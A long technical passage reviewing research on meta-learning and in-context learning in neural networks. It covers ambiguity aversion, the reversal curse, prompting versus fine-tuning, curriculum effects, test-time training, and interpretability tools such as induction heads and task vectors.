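Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, illustrate this with boxes of ten marbles. The agent chooses a box and receives a payoff for one marble drawn at random: 0 for white, +1 for green and −1 for red. A box of white marbles and a box with five green and five red both pay 0 on average, so a Bayes-optimal agent has no preference. Now suppose the second box contains only blue marbles, whose value the agent doesn't know. If its prior makes −1, 0 and +1 equally likely, the expected payoff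 is still 0, so the agent again has no preference and its ignorance doesn't affect its choice.

Other rules for valuing an action $a$ with payoff $r$ do make a difference:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(a) = \mathbb{E}[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}[r], \qquad Q_{\text{amb}}(a) = \min_{p \in \Delta}\, \mathbb{E}_p[r]$$

With a negative $\beta$, the first rule penalises variable payoffs. The second uses the most pessimistic prior in a set $\Delta$. Both would select the white marbles over the blue ones if the priors in $\Delta$ differ about blue.

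People disagree about whether avoiding ambiguity is rational. Critics think a rational agent should always be able to settle on a prior, while defenders reply that it makes little sense to act confidently on a made-up prior. Avoiding ambiguity also differs from acting on a single pessimistic prior. An agent that avoids an unknown mixture because it expects mostly red marbles should start to prefer that mixture if red and green swap payoffs, whereas an agent that avoids ambiguity will avoid the mixture both times.

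Grau-Moya and colleagues produced these attitudes by changing the agent's experience in training. For risk, they made the environment respond to the agent's value estimates. They multiplied the probability of each outcome by $e^{\beta V}$, where $V$ was the value the agent gave that outcome, and then rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1. With $\beta = -1$, an agent that valued green at +1 and red at −1 would draw green from the mixed box only 12% of the time instead of 50%, and would learn to value that box at about −0.76. The white box would keep its value of 0. Agents trained with an approximate version of this procedure remained cautious in tests where the marbles were no longer biased against them.

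In the ambiguity experiment, 20 agents trained separately on white, green and red marbles. They agreed about familiar boxes but disagreed about boxes with new colours. Another network, the top policy, then learned to choose using only the average and spread of the 20 agents' estimates. Its training included blue marbles, which the agents had never seen. The final test introduced yellow marbles, which were new to the top policy too. The system avoided boxes with many yellow marbles if blue had paid −1 in training, and sought them out if blue had paid +1. A similar system in a small grid world picked up fewer marbles of a new colour after bad experiences with novelty, but it also missed some green ones.

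With this method, the system treats yellow as it learned to treat blue, so it has a prior about novelty, which may also be wrong. It detects new situations mainly through disagreement among the 20 agents, so it can miss one if they all happen to make the same mistake.

The later paper *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) builds caution into the decision rule instead of training it in. Its agents hold a set of possible probabilities and choose the action whose worst case is best. In one test, the agent had two options whose chances of giving a reward could change at every step in an unknown way. It did not switch to the option that had given rewards more often, which is sensible if an adversary sets the odds but can otherwise miss rewards. The conventional agents in the comparison had extreme priors, each certain of one possibility,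 so the test shows little about how conventional agents with well-chosen priors would perform.

Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, use "ambiguity" in a different sense, for contexts that leave many familiar tasks possible. They trained transformers on sequences from about 12,000 related random processes and compared the predictions with ideal ones. The predictions were very close to ideal for the first few symbols, least accurate shortly afterwards, when many processes were still possible, and better again as the evidence accumulated. Larger models had the same problem. Sampling several plausible tasks, predicting from each and averaging the results helped a model with 1.1 million parameters but made the largest model worse. So even on familiar tasks, a network's predictions can reflect its uncertainty poorly when that uncertainty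 is greatest.

### How to test for these failures

Tests that vary the examples but draw every task from the training distribution will miss most of these failures. Testers learn more by moving the tasks away from that distribution in steps, as Goddard and colleagues did with angles and Rabinowitz did with the strengths of modes, and plotting the error against the number of examples at each step.

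*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) reports that on familiar linear tasks with 20 inputs, a transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. If the error on an unfamiliar task falls more slowly than this but keeps falling, the task may just have a low prior probability in the network. If the error levels off well above the noise, training may have ruled the task out. For example, the learner that allowed only biases between 0.4 and 0.6 can never estimate the 0.9 coin's bias with a squared error below 0.09.

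Slow improvement can also have causes other than an unfamiliar task. One term in the error bound from *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* shrinks only as $k^{-1/(d_x+d_y)}$ with $k$ examples, where $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the dimensions of the inputs and answers. If these add up to ten, halving that term takes about 1,000 times as many examples, and more pretraining does not reduce it. A prompt longer than any in training may also hurt performance. Fitting an ordinary learner to the same examples helps separate these explanations. If the ordinary learner keeps improving after the meta-learner has stopped, the examples contain information that the meta-learner is not using.

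Measuring each part of the task separately also helps. Without this, the LSTM trained on frequencies 3 to 5 would have seemed to be learning a mixed curve until it had fitted those three waves.

It is hard to know how unfamiliar a task is to a language model. Lampinen and colleagues recommend testing whether models can learn genuinely new tasks in context and relating the results to the tasks in training, but few testers can search a model's training text for everything that resembles their task. Users can still learn from a flat error curve that more examples of the same kind are unlikely to help.

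## Do language models learn differently from a prompt and from fine-tuning?

When adding more examples to a prompt stops helping, a user can fine-tune the model on them instead. Prompting and fine-tuning both start from the same pretrained model, so comparing them is more direct than comparing Rabinowitz's LSTMs with ordinary networks. But this also means that a fine-tuned language model, unlike an ordinary learner, doesn't start from small random weights. Since text has no agreed set of modes, researchers have mostly measured what a model can do with new information after learning it, and only occasionally how the learning progressed.

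### Facts that work in one direction

The best-known difference between learning from a prompt and learning from fine-tuning concerns word order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, either all with the name first or all with the description first. On facts trained with the description first, the largest model gave the right name for 96.7% of new prompts containing the description, but the right description for only 0.1% of prompts containing the name. On facts trained with the name first, it was right 50.0% of the time in the trained direction and 0% in the other.

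After the model had learned a fact with the name before the description, prompting it with the description made the correct name no more probable than a random one. Changing the model's size, enlarging the data set and adding other facts that appeared in both orders did not help.

Berglund and colleagues suspect that the same thing happens in pretraining. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because they did not know what GPT-4's training text contained, and because the second test used only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly.

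*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test of reversal needs a true inverse. "Mary is Tom's mother" implies "Tom is Mary's son", but "dogs are mammals" does not imply "mammals are dogs". A model that swapped the terms of every sentence would make a different mistake, since it would infer statements that don't follow.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) explains the failure in a simplified transformer. We can picture a table with a row for each term the model might read and a column for each term it might predict. Training on "Barrington, then director" raises the number in Barrington's row and the director's column. The reversed question depends on a different number, the one in the director's row and Barrington's column. The paper proves that training on forward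 facts alone leaves all the reverse entries at zero, so the right answer scores no higher than any other.

GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact that is in its prompt. Attention can search the prompt for either term and find the other one next to it. However, not all models do this reliably. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) gave models about the size of GPT-2 a sentence stating who someone's son was, then tested the relation in reverse. An ordinary model of this size tended to favour the wrong name, but this problem seems to go away in larger models such as Mistral.

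Berglund and colleagues call the reversal curse a failure of meta-learning. Writers often restate a fact in the opposite order, so a text that contains "A is B" is more likely than other texts to contain "B is A". A learner that had picked up this regularity would raise the probability of "B is A" after learning "A is B". Pretraining can teach a model to do this within a document, because predicting the later restatement lowers the loss. But pretraining does not optimize the model to change in a useful way when a later gradient step updates its weights.

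Some training methods do produce models that can answer reversed questions, for example by hiding words anywhere in a sentence and having the model predict them from the words on both sides. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two such methods on four sets of reversal tests. The methods worked only if the model had to predict the term that the reversed question asks for at some point during training. The models' internal representations also seemed to store each direction separately. If so, these methods teach the model the reverse direction as a separate fact, rather than teaching it one fact that it can use both ways.

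### The same data by both routes

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned the model on a data set or put the data set in its prompt, then checked whether it gave the right answer a higher probability than several wrong ones. Except for the facts about celebrities from Berglund and colleagues, the data consisted of statements about invented things, so the model could not have learned the answers in pretraining.

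| Test | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed celebrity facts | From a description to a name | Near perfect in context, near zero after fine-tuning |
| Reversed comparisons | Femp are more dangerous than glon, so glon are less dangerous than femp | Smaller advantage for context |
| Syllogisms | All glon are yomp and all troff are glon, so all troff are yomp | Large advantage for context, though fine-tuning beat chance |
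| Reversals and syllogisms within a structured body of knowledge | Gruds are a type of abmes, so abmes include gruds | Moderate advantage for context |
| A category about which the data state one fact | Only the category's parent is known | Hard by either route, with little difference |

The near-zero score on celebrities exaggerates how much the model failed to learn from fine-tuning. Each question had four possible names, so a model that had not learned the reversal would have scored about 25% by guessing. The fine-tuned model scored lower because it had also learned to always prefer names it had been trained to produce at the end of a sentence, and the correct names had appeared only at the beginning.

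The structured data set contained 2,200 short documents describing 110 categories of animals and objects, modelled on real ones but given nonsense names. After fine-tuning alone, the model answered some reversed questions about these categories correctly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts can also help a model infer the answer. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may fail to reverse it directly, but "eagles have wings" is also evidence that eagles are birds. The reversal curse may therefore be less severe for facts that are connected to many others than for the isolated sentences used in most tests.

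In-context learning did better than fine-tuning on the largest data sets, even though the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents. Lampinen and colleagues left out the rest because the model did worse with long prompts and many of the facts were repeated across documents. But the advantage depended on the wording and the model. When they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, accuracy in context fell considerably. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller model, did worse in context than after fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. They tested only Gemini models.

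A preliminary experiment also varied the number of examples from which the model had to learn an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, in which, for instance, sin becomes "meep". When the examples were in the prompt, the model learned most of what it was going to learn almost at once, and its performance barely changed as more were added. Fine-tuning started out worse but improved steadily with more examples.

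### Storing conclusions in the weights

Fine-tuning can match in-context learning if the missing inferences are added to the training data. Lampinen and colleagues prompted a language model to rephrase and reverse each training sentence, and to infer what followed from combining one document with the others. They then fine-tuned Gemini on the original data and these inferences. Accuracy rose to about the level of in-context learning on reversed celebrity facts, and exceeded it on many of the structured tests.

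Everything in the added sentences followed from the original documents, so they contained no new information about the invented world. The model drew the conclusions in its activations, and gradient descent then stored them. Training on these sentences gives the model direct practice at more of the questions it will face, but it doesn't make gradient descent any better at drawing conclusions. This explanation fits the finding of Coda-Forno and colleagues that a model has to practise predicting a term before it can give that term as an answer.

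When a document stated the same fact in several ways, fine-tuning worked better if each sentence was a separate training example. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that the earlier sentences otherwise make the later ones easy to predict. With the usual log loss, the training signal on the correct word's score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that word. If the context raises $p$ from 0.50 to 0.99, the signal becomes 50 times weaker, so in-context learning can prevent the weights from learning the same thing.

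*Latent learning* (2025) proposes a different remedy, a memory of specific episodes. It argues that what a network learns in its weights stays tied to the task and format of the original experience, and that such a memory would allow more flexible reuse. The name comes from experiments on rats, which seemed to learn things about a maze that were useless at the time but might help later. For a language model, a memory of past episodes could put an old document back into the prompt when a new question makes it relevant, so the model would not have to work out every possible use in advance.

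### When fine-tuning does better

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, reached a more favourable conclusion about fine-tuning. They taught artificial languages made of strings of symbols to 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. A grammar generates each language by repeatedly replacing a symbol with one of several sequences, much as a sentence expands into phrases and then words. The models received 1 to 1,024 example strings without instructions, either in the prompt or for fine-tuning.

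To test what a model had learned, Ghosh and colleagues compared its loss on new strings from the language with its loss on strings made ungrammatical by a single edit. Their score is the probability that a random correct string has a lower loss than a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A low loss on correct strings alone does not prove that a model knows the rules, because the models' loss also fell on slightly incorrect strings as they saw more examples.

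After fine-tuning on 512 strings, every model scored above 0.99. In-context learning varied much more. With up to 32 examples, the average score ranged from 0.78 for the Qwen models to 0.59 for Llama 3. Fine-tuning usually did better with the same number of examples, although a few models, including Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, did almost as well in context. In-context learning was also more sensitive to the choice of symbols. It worked worst with tokens that the model had rarely seen in pretraining, even though the grammar was the same.

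The advantage disappeared when Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five rules of the grammar and tested the models without further training. Prompting and fine-tuning did about equally well, and both worked only on the language closest to the original.

Ghosh and colleagues also asked whether the same strings are easy or difficult under prompting and fine-tuning. The losses were positively correlated, but the correlation was below 0.8 and tended to fall as the number of examples grew. They conclude that the two methods have similar biases when the model has only partly learned the language, and different biases once it has learned it better. The early agreement may be partly due to the shared starting point, because a few examples do not move either version far from the pretrained model. The later disagreement is also hard to interpret, because a perfect learner would give most strings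 in these languages a similar loss per symbol. As learning improves, the correlation may therefore depend increasingly on small leftover errors. The lower correlation shows that the errors differ, but not that the two versions learned the grammar's rules in a different order.

### Why the studies disagree

Most of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tasks. New strings from the same language resemble the training strings, and gradient descent is good at accumulating statistics over hundreds of such examples. Lampinen and colleagues mostly asked for conclusions that the training text had never stated in that form. The two sets of results are closer than they first appear, because Ghosh and colleagues found no advantage for fine-tuning outside the original language. But changing a grammar differs from reversing a fact, because the example strings don't imply which rules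 an experimenter will change. In-context learning therefore had no unstated conclusion to draw from them.

Earlier comparisons often gave either prompting or fine-tuning better conditions. Ghosh and colleagues list studies that used different model sizes or numbers of examples, and others that fine-tuned for only one to five passes through the data. They allowed up to 50 passes and chose the best number for each run, as well as the best number of repetitions for the prompt. But nobody has equalised the amount of computation. Fine-tuning takes a lot of computation before the model answers anything, whereas a long prompt adds computation to every answer.

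The choice of metric explains less here than in some older studies. Raw loss can differ between prompting and fine-tuning simply because only the prompted model reads a long prompt. Ghosh and colleagues and Lampinen and colleagues both avoided this problem by testing whether a model preferred right answers to wrong ones under the same conditions.

The models may matter as well, since Gemini 1.5 Flash had been trained to follow instructions and the 18 open models had not. The results from Flash-8B suggest that a weaker model can lose the advantage of context entirely. On MNLI, a collection of English sentence pairs, Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning also generalised better to a different distribution, unlike in their experiments on artificial languages. They suspect that some models' pretraining data included MNLI, and note that natural text has no clear boundary between familiar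 and unfamiliar examples.

### The order of examples

In-context learning can benefit from grouping related examples, while in-weight learning works better when they are mixed. In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) studied what happens when one network can learn in both ways at once.

Each item had two features, such as the length and angle of a line, with eight possible values for each. In the rule-like version, one feature determined an item's category, so short lines might belong to category A and long lines to category B. In the rotated version, the boundary between the categories ran diagonally, so both features mattered. The network saw 16 items from each category, either in two blocks or in random order.

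A transformer trained from random weights learned both the rule-like and the rotated versions better when the items were mixed. When the items came in blocks, it forgot category A while learning category B. Russin and colleagues then meta-trained a transformer on many rule-like tasks with blocked examples. With its weights frozen, this transformer could learn a new rule from its context, and it was more accurate when the items came in blocks. It struggled with the rotated version.

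When this meta-trained network could also update its weights, the task determined whether it learned mainly from context or through weight changes. On blocked, rule-like tasks, it got nearly everything right from the context, so gradient descent had little error to correct and the weights barely changed. On rotated tasks, it made many mistakes, which led to large weight updates. These updates caused forgetting, so the network did better when items were mixed.

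People show a similar pattern. Russin and colleagues based their task on a human experiment in which blocks helped by 0.47 standard deviations when a simple rule defined the categories, and mixing helped by 0.33 when there was no simple rule. The network produced both effects with a single set of weights, whereas psychologists have often explained such results by proposing two separate learning systems, one for rules and one for gradual practice.

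A second task tested whether the network could combine what it had learned. Five colours and five animals specified positions on a grid, so "blue" might give the column and "alligator" the row. The network saw nine of the 25 combinations, making up one full row and one full column, and had to place the other 16. With in-weight learning alone, it learned the nine but failed on the rest. After meta-training, it could work out the position of a blue alligator from examples of other blue animals and other alligators in its context.

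*Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024), an earlier version of the study, tests GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on a text version of this task. Both models combined colours and animals well, did better when the examples came in blocks, and did badly when the grid was rotated. Nobody had designed their training text to produce this pattern. Russin and colleagues speculate that it arises because writers tend to put related things together.

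The experiments show that one network can produce the human pattern, but they don't show that people acquired it in the same way. In the meta-trained networks, the advantage of blocks came from the tasks that the experimenters chose for the outer loop. In people, it may have other causes, such as a limited working memory.

Learning in context also has a drawback, because the network does not retain information that it did not have to store. Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025) describes the same trade-off in people, who tend to remember a task better if they found it difficult. According to Michael Frank, one of the researchers, mistakes cue the brain to update long-term memory more than error-free learning does.

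### Teaching two kinds of learner

These results illustrate Rabinowitz's warning about teachers who expect the wrong learning trajectory. Presenting one topic at a time may help a model that reads the lessons in its prompt, but cause forgetting if the same model learns them by fine-tuning. Rabinowitz argued that different learners may need radically different curricula, even for the same task.

Human feedback may go wrong for a similar reason. In a 2018 experiment by Ho and colleagues, people's corrections led virtual agents astray. Ho and colleagues thought people meant their feedback as communication, while the agents treated it as a reward to maximise. Rabinowitz suggests that people may also have expected the agents to learn along a different path. The evidence doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, and a teacher could easily make both mistakes.

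A teacher cannot assume that a meta-learner will learn like a person. Rabinowitz expected learning to follow a different course in systems that have very strong priors or limited capacity, and in systems general enough that they must first work out which task they face. All three conditions may apply to people, and the last also applies to language models.

Fine-tuning can also change how a model learns from its prompt. *Contrast Matters* (2026) studied fine-tuning in which every training item comes with labelled examples in its context, so that the fine-tuning acts as a short extra outer loop. It covered four language models and eight test sets in translation, database queries and the conversion of sentences into formal commands. When the examples in training were random, the models gained little from related examples later on, because training had done little to reward using the context.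 When the examples always resembled the item, the models could copy labels without learning the rule. They tended to do so, and did worse on items with no close match. A mixture of similar and dissimilar examples avoided both problems.

### Context or weights?

In October 2026, Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, proposed a common measure for the two routes. It is the number of bits that the new data save when the model predicts answers to further questions. On average, the saving is

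$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gain}] = I(Q; Z) + \mathrm{KL}(P_Q \,\|\, p_0) - \text{decoding loss}$$

Here $Q$ is the answer to a question and $Z$ is the model's memory of the data, either its activations or its fine-tuned weights. The first term is the information the memory holds about the answer. The second, the prior repair, measures how far the model's original predictions $p_0$ were from the overall frequencies of answers $P_Q$. The decoding loss is how far the model's predictions fall short of the best predictions its memory allows.

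A coin example shows the three parts. Suppose half of all coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%. Before seeing any flips, a model spreads its probability evenly over "heads", "tails", "yes" and "no", because it has no information about what kind of answer to expect. Learning that only heads and tails occur improves its predictions by 1 bit per flip. Identifying the kind of coin adds another 0.53 bits. If the model's memory identifies a heads-biased coin but its output gives heads a probability of only 0.7, it loses 0.17 bits in decoding. The total gain is then 1.36 bits per flip.

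Examples with random labels can help a model for the same reason, since they still reveal the format and the possible answers. Chlon and Huang show that a context with no information about the answer can help as much as correcting the model's prior would, but no more. A model that improves after a few examples has therefore not necessarily learned the task they illustrate.

They compared learning from context with fine-tuning in a small transformer trained on linear regression. Its attention was limited to the last 8 or 16 examples, while fine-tuning could use them all. Fine-tuning predicted better from 128 examples onwards with the 8-example window, and from 256 with the 16-example window. When all the examples fitted in the window, every fine-tuning schedule they tried made the predictions worse, and learning from context did better. This agrees with Lampinen and colleagues' results on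 invented mathematics, where learning from context was best with few examples and fine-tuning kept improving.

The amount of data at which training on the task overtakes in-context learning depends on the task and the model. In predicting air pressure around aircraft wings, a conventional network trained from scratch overtook an in-context learner between 32 and 128 designs. On two tabular datasets, the in-context learner TabPFN still beat a standard method based on decision trees when both had 128 rows.

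The formula holds for any model and any data, so it cannot explain why a particular model learns well or badly, but it does help locate a failure. GPT-2 predicted new Shakespeare passages better, by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token, after fine-tuning on four passages than with the same four in its prompt. The prompt contained all the information, so GPT-2 must have been using it poorly. The reversal curse also looks like a decoding loss. A fine-tuned model that can complete a fact in one direction has information about it in its weights, but cannot use that information when asked about the fact in the reverse direction.

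### Updating the weights during use

A model can also learn in both ways at once, by taking gradient steps on a document while reading it. This is a form of test-time training, and for text its older name is dynamic evaluation. Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, tested a simple version on recent open models. Each model predicted a passage of 128 tokens, then took one gradient step on it, changing only some of the weights in its later layers. Saka reset the weights before each new document.

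In models that use ordinary softmax attention, these gradient steps reduced the loss over a book by 5% to 8%. For the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, extending the context from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens lowered the loss only from 3.093 to 3.091, while taking gradient steps with the 2,000-token context lowered it to 2.922. The gradient steps had adapted the model to the book's vocabulary and style, and the gain was already visible in the first tenth of the book. Word frequencies are among the first things that language models learn in pretraining, so it makes sense that a few gradient steps would pick them up.

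Updating a model's weights on a long text did not help it find specific information in that text. On a test that hides facts in a long text, Qwen3.8-27B scored 87% with the whole text in its prompt and 40% with only the end. After gradient steps on the whole text, it scored 38% with only the end in its prompt. The smaller Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern.

The gradient steps barely helped with ordinary prediction either in Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B, where they reduced the loss by less than 1%. These models replace most of their softmax attention with layers that keep a matrix $S$ of activations and update it for every token, roughly by the rule

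$$S_t = S_{t-1} - \beta_t\,(S_{t-1}k_t - v_t)\,k_t^\top$$

where $k_t$ is the token's key, $v_t$ its value and $\beta_t$ a step size. The bracket is the error made when the matrix tries to recall the value from the key, so the update is a step of gradient descent on that error. Whether or not other transformers learn to carry out gradient descent, the designers of these layers built it in. Saka concludes that the layers already make most of the adjustment that changing the weights would provide. The comparison supports this, although the two groups of models may also differ in how their developers trained them.

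Saka also tried to store particular facts. After 20 gradient steps on each of 100 facts, Qwen3.8-27B correctly answered 78% of rephrased questions in the question-and-answer layout used for training. In the model's usual chat format, it correctly answered only 30%, compared with 80% when the fact was in the prompt. In a separate test, storing 30 facts in Qwen3-4B cut its score on school mathematics problems from 86.5% to 48.5%. Much of this drop occurred because the model left out the expected marker before the answer, but its score still fell by 14 points under more lenient grading.

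Saka trained a model on the text of a rule for sorting triples of numbers. The model could recite the rule but applied it no better than chance. Saka then put the rule in the prompt, had the model label new cases, and trained it to reproduce those labels without the rule. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the trained model scored 0.83, compared with 0.84 with the rule in its prompt. The model first used the rule in context, and gradient descent then stored the results in its weights, as with the inferences that Lampinen and colleagues added to their data.

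These limits apply to models whose pretraining did not prepare them for updates during use. Saka cites newer systems, including Titans and TTT-E2E, whose outer loop, like MAML's, trains the network to benefit from its own updates. Some of these systems do get better at retrieving information.

Published comparisons on the leading closed models are hard to find, and the newest model in any of these experiments is Qwen3.8-27B. Lampinen and colleagues identified models that reason before answering as a gap in the evidence. Such a model might avoid the reversal curse in some cases by writing down a stored fact and then reversing it in context. If asked whether glon are more dangerous than femp, it can use the two words in the question to try to recall the sentence it learned. A question about who directed "A Journey Through Time" is harder, because the stored fact begins with the director's name,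 which the question doesn't include.

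## How should a network that learns while it runs be interpreted?

An ordinary learner stores everything it has learned in its weights, so researchers can concentrate on them to explain what it does after training. A meta-learner's weights hold its learning rule and prior, while its activations hold what it has learned about the current task, and its behaviour depends on both. For example, the network that predicts coin flips gives heads a probability of 11/12 after ten heads and 1/12 after ten tails, even though its weights are the same in both cases.

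### State, update rule and readout

An explanation of such a network must cover three parts from the earlier equations: the state $s$, the update rule $g$ and the readout $f$, which turns the state into an output. In the ideal coin network, the state is the counts of heads and tails, the update rule adds each flip to those counts, and the readout is $(h+1)/(t+2)$, where $h$ is the number of heads and $t$ is the total number of flips. After 7 heads and 3 tails, someone who knew only the state, (7, 3), could not tell whether the network would predict 0.67 or 0.70. They would need the readout to calculate the prediction, and the update rule as well to calculate how another flip would change it.

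Outputs alone do not show which part of a network performs which step. The coin network could start at (0, 0) and add the extra head and tail in its readout, or start at (1, 1) and use the plain fraction. Its predictions would be the same, but the prior would be in the readout in the first case and in the starting state in the second. If a transformer counts the flips only when it makes a prediction, a researcher who looks for a running count among its stored keys and values might find none and wrongly conclude that the network learned nothing from the flips.

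### Comparing predictions and decoding activations

One way to study a meta-learner is to compare its predictions with those of candidate algorithms, such as an ideal Bayesian learner or gradient descent, on the same observations, without examining its internals. Rabinowitz extended the comparison to the whole function the network computes at each step by copying the network's state and testing the copies. *Meta-learned models of cognition* applies the Bayesian comparison to psychology, through a research programme that uses meta-learned systems to model human thinking.

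The candidate learning rule that best matches a network's predictions may still be wrong, and a test can't distinguish between rules that make the same predictions on its data. For example, a rule that counts all flips and one that counts only the last ten make identical predictions for the first ten flips of any episode. After ten heads followed by ten tails, the first rule gives a 0.50 probability of heads and the second gives 0.08. Good tests therefore use data on which the candidate rules disagree.

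Researchers often find out what the state contains by training a probe, a small model that reads activations (Rabinowitz's probes were test inputs). They collect activations from many episodes, label each with a quantity such as the number of heads so far, and train the probe to estimate that quantity. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but the probe may be doing the calculation itself, for example by adding up flips that the network stored separately and never counted.

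Running the same analysis on an untrained network gives a useful baseline. Mikulik and colleagues' translations between internal states often worked about as well before training as after it. Biderman and colleagues mention two other tools that can give plausible-looking interpretations of networks whose weights are still random: sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many simpler features, and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output.

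Changing the state is a stronger test than decoding it. Suppose a researcher finds what looks like the pair of counts in a recurrent network and changes (7, 3) to (17, 3). If the readout uses these counts, the predicted probability of heads should rise from 0.67 to 18/22, or 0.82. The next flip then tests the update rule. If it is tails, a network that updates the edited counts will predict 18/23, or 0.78, while one that recalculates them from a separate record of the flips will predict 8/13, or 0.62.

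### Induction heads

The best-understood learning mechanism in transformers is the induction head, one of the circuits described earlier in networks trained on Markov chains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, illustrates it with the sequence A B C A B, where the next token should be C. A previous-token head in an earlier layer records at C that the previous token was B. At the second B, the induction head finds that record and copies C. Elhage and colleagues discovered the previous-token head in 2021, in a transformer with two attention layers and no feedforward layers.

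An induction head can be explained in terms of its state, update rule and readout. The state is the list of tokens, each marked with the token before it. The update rule adds another marked token to the list, and the readout searches the list for matches. If "apple" has appeared five times in a prompt, followed three times by "car" and twice by "bird", an idealised induction head gives "car" a probability of 60% and "bird" 40%. It learns these frequencies from the prompt alone, but it never predicts a pair it has not seen.

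To find induction heads, researchers can feed a model a random sequence twice and look for heads that, during the repeat, attend to the token that followed the current one the first time. This attention pattern doesn't show whether the model depends on the head, so they also disable the head and measure what the model can no longer do. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, such experiments show that induction heads support in-context learning in small attention-only models. In larger models with feedforward layers, the mechanism is more complicated.

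Finding an induction head in one network is weak evidence of how another network learns. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) reports clear induction heads in a transformer pretrained on copying and none in one pretrained on linear regression. Even when a network has induction heads, they may be wired differently from the textbook version. In one of the four circuits that Gibson and colleagues traced, the signals for matching and copying ran mainly through a feedforward layer, which an induction head does not need.

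### Task and function vectors

An induction head copies particular tokens, but some tasks require the network to apply a rule to an item it has not seen in the prompt. Researchers have looked in the activations for a compact summary of the rule, called a task vector or function vector. They compute it from a prompt with examples, then add it to the activations while the model processes a new input without examples. The vector works if the model then performs the task. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* ("in-context learning of representations"), credit the discovery of these vectors to Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2023).

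Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, measured how much of the state such a summary takes up. They gave the language model Llama-3-8B prompts with 12 examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a new item. The model answered 66.0% correctly, compared with 40.0% without usable examples. Tang and colleagues then copied the activations at the final token of the prompt with usable examples into layer 30 of the run without them.

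| Activations inserted | Accuracy | Share of the gap restored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 0% |
| All 4,096 dimensions | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| 73 directions linked to the task | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| The remaining 4,023 directions | 40.0% | 0% |

Inserting the learned directions from a prompt about a different relation made the model's answer follow that relation 58.8% of the time. The same number of random directions did so only 2.3% of the time, and directions from an unrelated task 3.3%, so the choice of directions matters more than their number.

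Whether these directions represent the task is less clear. Layer 30 is near the end of the model's 32 layers, so the model may already have worked out the answer by then. Because the inserted activations came from a prompt about the same item, the directions could encode the answer "Paris" rather than the task "find the capital". The swaps have the same weakness, because they used items that appear in both relations. A stricter test would insert activations from a prompt about France into one about Japan. The model should then answer Tokyo if the activations encode the task, or Paris if they encode the answer. Gibson and colleagues' swaps between Markov chains came closer to this test, because later layers still had to combine the inserted vector with the current state.

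Tang and colleagues also note the general problem that replacing a few directions can steer a model's behaviour through a route the model does not normally use. Successful steering therefore shows what can change the output, which may not be what originally produced it.

Still, vectors like these could help researchers follow learning as it happens. Tang and colleagues measured how far the examples moved the model's activations along the learned directions, using 50 different sets of examples for each relation. With one example, the movement depended heavily on which example it was, but the movements became more alike as the number of examples grew, with most of the change between one and four. An estimate of the task should likewise depend less on the particular data as more data arrive.

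### Representations that follow the prompt

A prompt can also change how a model represents familiar words. Park and colleagues placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a 4 × 4 grid. They took a random walk between neighbouring words and gave the resulting list to Llama-3.1-8B without describing the grid. At each stage they averaged each word's activations over the last 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two dimensions of greatest variation. As the list grew, the layout of the words came to resemble the grid.

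To measure the resemblance, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\|h_i - h_j\|^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. If three words in a chain A–B–C have activations 0, 1 and 2, the two links contribute 1 each. If the activations are 0, 2 and 1, the links contribute 4 and 1. In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at naming valid neighbours.

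The most prominent pattern in a network's activations may not be the one that determines its output. Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in the wrong order around a ring. The model's activations kept the normal order of the week in their two strongest dimensions, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth, so a plot of only the first two would have missed it. Yet given enough context, the model followed the new order.

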